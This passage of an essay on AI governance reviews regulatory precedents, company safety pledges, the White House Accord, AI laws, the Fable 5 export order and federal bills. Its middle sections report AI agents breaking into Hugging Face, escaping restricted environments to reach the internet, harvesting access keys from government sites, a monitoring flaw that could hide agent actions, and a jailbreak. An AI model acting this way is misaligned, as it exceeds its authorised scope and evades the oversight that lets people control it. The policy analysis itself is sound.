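Even an independent regulator can depend on a firm's data. Chubu Electric applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company told Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority that it had estimated the strongest shaking the plant might face by simulating 20 seismic waves and choosing the one closest to their average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), Chubu employees had first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others to make it look average.

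Suppose honest simulations would have produced an average shaking of 1,000 units. An employee who wants 850 can run many more simulations, choose one that gives 850, and keep 19 others that average about the same. The NRA would receive a set of 20 with a representative wave in the middle, as the method requires. It could discover the trick only by seeing the discarded simulations or running its own.

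Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, learned of Chubu Electric's improper earthquake data for the Hamaoka plant from a whistleblower, who contacted it in February 2025. It had broadly approved the company's estimate in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). In January 2026 the NRA said it was scrapping the review. Outside lawyers later found misconduct in at least 208 of the 225 suspect assessments. They also found that workers had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

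The NRA acted once it learned of the data scandal. Chubu withdrew its applications, its president and chairman resigned, and the company expected a special loss of 380 billion yen (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026)). On 1 December Xinhua cited Japanese media reports that the NRA's secretariat had put the case at the most serious of four levels and that a penalty was expected by the end of the year.

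### Making the firm prove that its product is safe

Medicines, like aircraft and reactors, need permission before they are used. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than 100 people. Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, initially 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

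In 1960 FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request delayed the deadline for a decision. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States. The next year Congress required that every new drug have the FDA's explicit approval and evidence that it works.

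A firm can benefit from missing data when officials have to prove that its product is dangerous. Requiring the firm to prove that the product is safe gives it a reason to produce the data, because it can't sell the product without them. The firm also has a reason to falsify the data, as Chubu's employees did, so the regulator still needs a way to check them.

Requiring approval before sale also leads to deaths when it delays a good medicine. For example, a regulator might review ten new drugs, nine of which would each save 500 lives a year and one of which would kill 6,000 people before anyone noticed. A one-year review that catches the dangerous drug prevents 6,000 deaths, but the delay leads to 4,500. A two-year review leads to 9,000, so it does more harm than good unless it catches something else.

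Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. Companies spend most of that time on clinical trials, and the FDA's review usually takes about a year. Officials may still be too cautious, because the public sees the harm a bad drug does but not the deaths caused by delaying a good one. Reviewers are seldom honored for approving a useful drug early, whereas President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for holding back thalidomide.

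In 1992 Congress tried to speed up drug reviews by letting the FDA charge companies fees if the agency agreed to meet deadlines. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Rivals may overtake a new AI model within months, so a year-long review could work almost like a ban. But a deadline of a few weeks could push testers into approving a model they do not yet understand.

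### Would an AI regulator hold firm?

An AI regulator would need independence from officials who promote the industry. But when the US Commerce Department reorganised its AI safety institute in 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it asked the center both to test models and to help American companies innovate. Amodei wants legal protection against political favouritism. Fixed terms like those of Japan's nuclear commissioners could provide some of that protection, but a legislature could still remove a limit from the regulator's control.

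Amodei would let the models be tested by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. How well private testing worked would depend heavily on who chose and paid the testers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, economists led by Esther Duflo tested a different arrangement. For more than 200 randomly chosen factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Letting AI developers choose their own testers would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

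Testers would also need the records of failed and discarded tests. Otherwise, a developer could run a hacking test 100 times and submit only the 20 most reassuring runs, much as Chubu did with its waves. Often only employees would know about this, so a protected way for them to report it could matter as much as the regulator's own expertise.

An aircraft can't carry passengers until the FAA approves it, and even a test flight needs the agency's permission. A regulator that could only block the release of AI models would have no control over testing, when AI may be most dangerous. It would have had no say, for example, over the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

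Foreign regulators can help when a domestic one hesitates, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX before the US did. They could keep an AI model out of their markets, but not stop its developer from using it at home. Only the developer's own government could do that, and it may hesitate for fear of falling behind foreign rivals.

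## Do scientists and AI companies keep the limits they set themselves?

If a government hesitates to halt its own developers, a lot depends on whether the people who build a technology will restrain themselves. Biologists restrained themselves in 1974, when they postponed a promising line of research before anyone had been hurt.

### Recombinant DNA

By 1974, researchers had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from one organism to the DNA of another. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, and some of them worried that an altered strain could escape and infect people. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking laboratories everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that gave them DNA from animal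 viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. Berg had no power to enforce this moratorium, but researchers appear to have observed it almost everywhere.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and not to do the most dangerous ones. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed working with bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. On the last evening, lawyers warned the participants that they could be liable if someone got hurt.

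The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee, and NIH could suspend or end grants to institutions that broke the rules.

Complying could set researchers back. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard needed a P4 laboratory to clone the human insulin gene, so it flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre, where contamination ruined the experiment. Meanwhile Genentech, a privately funded start-up, built the gene from chemicals, which required less containment, and announced its success that September.

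Some scientists broke the rules. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the public found out months later from a journalist. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. NIH took away some of his funding, and he resigned as head of his division.

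Compliance was high partly because the limit required little. The moratorium covered a narrow set of experiments and lasted less than a year for most of them. The scientists bound by the rules had helped write them, they knew each other's work, and most depended on the same funder. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, as tests suggested the danger was smaller than Berg had feared, so nobody learned whether biologists would have kept to a strict limit for decades.

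The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. In 1977 and 1978 Congress debated several bills to cover them but passed none, though Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the rules compulsory for every laboratory in the city. The guidelines also did not bind foreign governments. The organisers of Asilomar had left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was setting up Biopreparat, whose staff went on to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the work Berg had asked everyone to postpone.

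The leading AI developers get their money from investors and customers, more like Genentech than Harvard, so no single funder can stop them by withdrawing a grant.

### The first gene-edited children

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the changes on to their children.

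Scientists had broadly agreed that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences had called it irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. China's health ministry had banned it in 2003 but set no criminal penalty. He Jiankui forged an ethics approval and raised the money himself, so he didn't have to satisfy a real review committee or a funder. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly.

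In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited human embryo can face up to seven years in prison. The Chinese state punished the breach far more severely than his colleagues could have, but only after three edited children had been born.

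A scientific consensus can persuade nearly everyone and still fail if one exception is enough to cause harm. Suppose 1,000 people in the world are able to edit an embryo and each has a 0.1% chance of going ahead in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Far fewer organisations can train a frontier model, so the odds are better for AI. If each of six developers has the same 0.1% chance of breaking a limit, the chance that at least one does is about 0.6%. But an AI developer has much more to gain from breaking a limit than He Jiankui had, and its rivals' decisions affect its own.

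### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to state when a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that threshold. If it could not, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the governments present set no penalty for breaking the commitments.

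METR counted 12 companies that had published a framework by March 2025. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was one of the original signatories but still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

Even a late safety report can lead to an argument about what counts as a breach. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety details about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had described the early version as experimental, and no one had the authority to rule on the dispute.

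*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on an older set of promises, which the White House obtained in 2023, by checking their public disclosures against a detailed list of criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the files of parameters that a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores may partly reflect secrecy about security measures rather than neglect, because the method counts only what companies disclose publicly.

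The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes the broadest regular comparison. For its Summer 2026 edition it collected public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. These are the overall results and the grades in two of the areas, taken from the institute's two-page summary:

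| Company | Overall grade and score | Change since winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | None | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Down from C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | None | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Up from D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | Down from D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | None | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Down from D | D | F |
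| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Down from D | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | New | F | F |

The experts graded safety practices in general, so a company that promised little could keep every promise and still fail. Each expert also chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. At least two of them, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are prominent critics of the AI race.

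Their most important finding about promise-keeping, which does not depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

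### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known of these pledges. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a new version. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

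One reason Anthropic gave was that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others of the danger. It also said that governments had been slow to regulate and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to study the newest models.

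A pause by one company can raise or lower the total risk, depending on how its rivals respond. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, independently of the others. The total risk is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If one of them pauses and nothing else changes, it falls to about 3.0%. But if the paused company's customers and researchers move to its rivals, and the rivals then hurry and raise their risk to 1.4% each, the total rises to 1 − 0.986³, or about 4.1%. In this example, the pause backfires only if it makes each rival about a third more dangerous. Anthropic did not show that a pause would have that effect, though it could.

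Any of the four could make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will ever pause. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused the companies of changing the standards they had set themselves, and recommended that Anthropic restore its commitment. In Anthropic's defence, an honest weak promise is better than a strong one that a company expects to break. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as that point approached.

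### Pauses without a promise

Companies then held back several times in 2026, at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August the company announced that it had stopped part of its training, the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, for two weeks.

The second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. There had also been reports that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites and found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted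 environments, and they found some, including previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI itself designed the tests and judged the results good enough. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, it said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed, which does not rule out ways that are difficult or that a monitor would notice. The public learned only on 23 October, more than three weeks later, that training had resumed (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

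Outside researchers had recently worked inside OpenAI, but they left before the September pause and so could not check it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some staff, though OpenAI accompanied them on site and its devices never left the premises. Among other things, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An evaluator working on these terms might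 have been able to see whether a training run had stopped, but would have found it harder to tell the public if the run had secretly restarted.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders can check a cancelled release more easily than a pause in training, because they can see whether the model is on sale. But they don't know whether OpenAI's staff use it, and the company again ran the tests and made the decision.

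It is unclear how voluntary any of this was. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating several AI developers. Either the attack or the investigations could give a company reason to stop, regardless of its earlier promises.

By contrast, Amodei says no incident or suspected incident caused Anthropic's main delay. He announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic says it will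 wait longer if the improvements fall short in January.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's February policy might not have required it to give up any of its lead, so the company did roughly what it had promised in 2023, even though it had since cancelled that promise.

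A sceptical blogger objects in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and the blogger accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. I think the prospectus is the best outside evidence for the delay, and it exists because of securities law, which has nothing to do with AI safety. Shareholders do not seem to have minded the delay. The National reported that the shares were up 8.37% on the day of the essay, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

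Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, but it may use it in security and safety research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

This rule would be harder to check than the delay. Suppose an engineer uses the new model on the third day to find out why an earlier model ignores instructions. The work could make the next model both safer and better at following complicated instructions, which customers would pay for. An evaluator could read the engineer's request in the company's records but would still have to decide which purpose counted. Anthropic currently makes that decision itself.

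Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, who might eventually do such checks. Anthropic has begun working with some. But Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### The White House Accord

The voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September fits on one page. In the text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agrees to four layers of control:

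- Monitoring of its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and controls to stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether this monitoring works and has problems fixed.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

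The accord contains no safety limit in the sense used here. The signatories did not name an ability that a model must not have, or a result that would require them to stop training. They agreed to fix any problems they find and to meet regularly to write their own standards.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or agreed method of testing. If each company hires its own auditor, those auditors could file false reports, as pollution auditors did in Gujarat. A board committee may be more independent of the managers, but its members still have a duty to the company, which can lose money by stopping development.

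The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the rest of the industry. No statute backed NIH's guidelines either, but NIH could cut off a laboratory's funding. The companies did write that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

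Officials have since taken some steps to put the accord into practice. On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on the risks and opportunities of AI due within 120 days (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)). The force first met at the end of October. On 3 December its members met the signatories and set dates for the next steps (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

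The auditors are therefore due to start as much as a month before the companies have to agree on the minimum standards. The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses either date or whose auditor finds that its controls do not work.

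## What can governments already do to stop an AI model?

Unlike the White House Accord, several laws already let governments fine AI developers. In June 2026 the US government also used an older export law, and a new model came off the market in one evening.

### Laws written for frontier models

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test the model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the developer to fix a problem or withdraw the model from the European market.

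The AI Act also gives scientists a formal role. A panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU. The Commission then decides whether to investigate, and its powers cover only the European market.

California relies mainly on disclosure. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow their own safety framework. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to halt training or withdraw a model.

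New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes, and the final law doesn't include the prohibition. Illinois took the same approach with SB 315. Anthropic backed all three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

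Under the original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had some protection if victims sued them. This would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose lenient certifiers.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US export controls |
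|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California | The Commerce Department sees a security risk |
| Who inspects | The AI Office or its experts | No routine inspector | A new state office receives reports | The Commerce Department |
| What officials can stop | Release in the EU | Nothing | Nothing | Foreign nationals' access |
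| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
| Use so far | Incident reports | Published frameworks and reports | In force from 1 January 2027 | Fable 5, June 2026 |

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a developer or ordered one to change a model under the three AI laws. The EU's powers are only four months old, so its record is little evidence yet of whether the Commission is willing to use them.

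The laws have at least given regulators some information. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. LawAI warns, however, that the duty to report depends on the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which is based on consequences such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model escapes but is caught before it does any damage, the escape may not qualify, although regulators would learn a great deal from hearing about it.

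California's definition has a similar gap. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but not in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and hurt nobody, so lawyers could argue over whether California was entitled to a report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, examines how California is implementing SB 53. The law is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. Officials must still decide which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports to address first. Ziosi and her co-authors think California needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious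 incidents and an answer to recursive self-improvement. People with the expertise they want the state to acquire can move between employers. One author has since joined Anthropic, an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI, and another author now works for California's emergency office.

Early experience shows how a company can satisfy a disclosure law without revealing much. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He describes this as one submission for the law and a different one "for real". A company has a good legal reason to do this, because California can fine it for breaking whatever it files. It may therefore promise less in the official document than in the unofficial one.

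### What a fine would cost

If a developer sold $60 billion worth of AI services last year, the largest EU fine it could face would be 3% of that, or $1.8 billion. The leading American developers are so closely matched that a breach that saved three months could put this company ahead of the others.

The company would normally sell $15 billion worth of services in three months. If the fine is certain and half of any extra sales is profit, the breach pays for a $1.8 billion fine by raising those sales by $3.6 billion, or 24%. If the chance of punishment is 22%, as in the earlier example of deterrence, the expected fine is about $400 million and a rise of just over 5% is enough.

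The AI Act bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, which favours companies that grow quickly. If the developer had tripled its sales to $60 billion this year, the maximum fine would be based on last year's $20 billion and come to $600 million. An 8% rise in three months' sales would cover that, even if the developer were certain to be fined.

A lead can also raise a company's value long before it brings in revenue. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion before its stock market listing, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. If a few months' lead added 1% to that, shareholders would gain about $9.7 billion, more than five times the $1.8 billion fine. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which a company with annual sales of $60 billion takes in about every nine minutes.

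These sums don't include repeated fines, damage to a company's reputation, or losses if the Commission uses its power to remove a model from the European market. Removal could cost a developer much more than 3% of its turnover. But European hospitals, banks and ministries that relied on the model would lose it, so the Commission would face the smelter problem from the first section.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

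Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June 2026. It was a guarded version of Mythos 5, a model whose hacking skills Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. When someone asked Fable about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's software passed the question to an older model.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic apparently could not reliably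 tell which users were foreign (Free Press Journal), so it cut off access for everyone.

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The government said a trusted partner had found one, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also builds competing models.

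Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read particular code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. External testers had spent weeks looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock dangerous abilities in general, and had not found one. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and outsiders cannot compare its account with the government's evidence because the government did not publish any.

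The order's legal basis was shaky. The Harvard Law Review points out that one of the regulations Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by customers in certain countries, such as Russia and China. But the order covered foreigners from every country and did not explain what the military use was. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on new technology that is essential to national security. Anthropic might have answered that export rules exempt software already widely available. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented application of export law because it restricted the mere use of a model.

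Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best defence of the government. If officials believe that foreigners can unlock a powerful hacking tool, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later, because waiting for a full investigation could make the order pointless. This is a reasonable argument for a short suspension, but only if somebody independent examines the merits afterwards.

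That never happened. Anthropic's executives negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. NDTV Profit reports that neither side explained what had changed in the model.

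The episode shows that the US government can act fast, even against a commercial product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic obeyed even though it disagreed and had grounds for a lawsuit.

The case does not show that the government can enforce a scientific limit, because no such limit existed. Nobody had stated in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be to warrant a penalty. The same department made the accusation, judged it, chose the penalty, and settled the case in a private deal. If Anthropic was right that rival models could do the same, a consistent rule would have removed those models too.

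Politics may have influenced the decision. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation governments normally reserve for companies linked to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was challenging him in court (News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026)). Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) refers to "bad blood". But later in June the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, so it was not acting only against a company it disliked. OpenAI complied but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

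The order would also have done little to prevent the dangers that worry Pachocki. American employees could have kept using Mythos 5 to build its successor, since only foreigners needed a licence. Export controls also could not do much about a model whose parameters were already on the internet.

Developers still had no published standard to check a new model against. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that in August the administration refused to publish its long-awaited framework for access to frontier models. Even Anthropic, on the day it lost Fable, said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law set out a fair process based on technical facts.

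### Four proposals for a federal law

Several proposals would create such a process, or replace it with a ban.

| Proposal | What would trigger action | Who would decide | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations | The Commerce Department, with private auditors | Published safety plans, incident reports and audits |
| October draft | A threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A federal court | An initial suspension of 45 days |
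| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities | Congress, in advance | A permanent ban, and a pause until there are comprehensive rules |
| Amodei's principles | A failed test, or abilities that outrun safeguards | A public agency | A block on training or release, and a wait before a model helps build its successor |

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an under secretary of commerce would write the rules and license private verifiers, whom the very largest developers would have to hire. The under secretary could also change the compute threshold without a new law, which partly addresses the problem of a fixed cap. The bill would apply California's approach nationally and add the verifiers.

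The October draft would go further by letting a court suspend a model. In *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, Rijo (2026) reported that the draft's 37 pages never mention Anthropic and that he could not confirm who wrote them. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" the company had advocated since June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

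Under the draft, independent evaluators would assess the largest developers and their models every 180 days. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as this did not affect their independence. An evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington before the model could be suspended. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal body could suspend a model, and states could no longer write their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reports and evaluation.

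Commerce could hardly have stopped Fable 5 under these rules. A private letter would not have been enough, and a jailbreak that exposed minor software flaws would not have met the threshold for damage. The draft would protect companies against arbitrary orders, but it would also make justified orders harder to obtain. A judge would have to accept a prediction of disaster based on tests that can miss a model's abilities. With evaluations every six months, a developer might also train and use a new model before anyone assessed it.

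Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban instead of case-by-case decisions. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban in Persuasion. He says export controls and pre-release reviews treat AI as a dangerous tool, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own goals and nobody knows how to control one. Even under a ban, somebody would have to decide whether it covered a planned model. Current models already beat most people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, so that decision would depend heavily on how the law defined superintelligence.

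### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei set out what he wants a law to contain. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives a full summary:

- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most advanced models.
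- Each company would admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Government could block training or use when a model's abilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up.

Unlike current laws, these principles would cover models that a company never sells. The last principle resembles Pachocki's proposal. Like Pachocki, Amodei does not say which abilities or thresholds he means.

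He compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Suppose a developer needs d days to build each model with the help of the one before, and then waits w days. It can complete

365 / (d + w)

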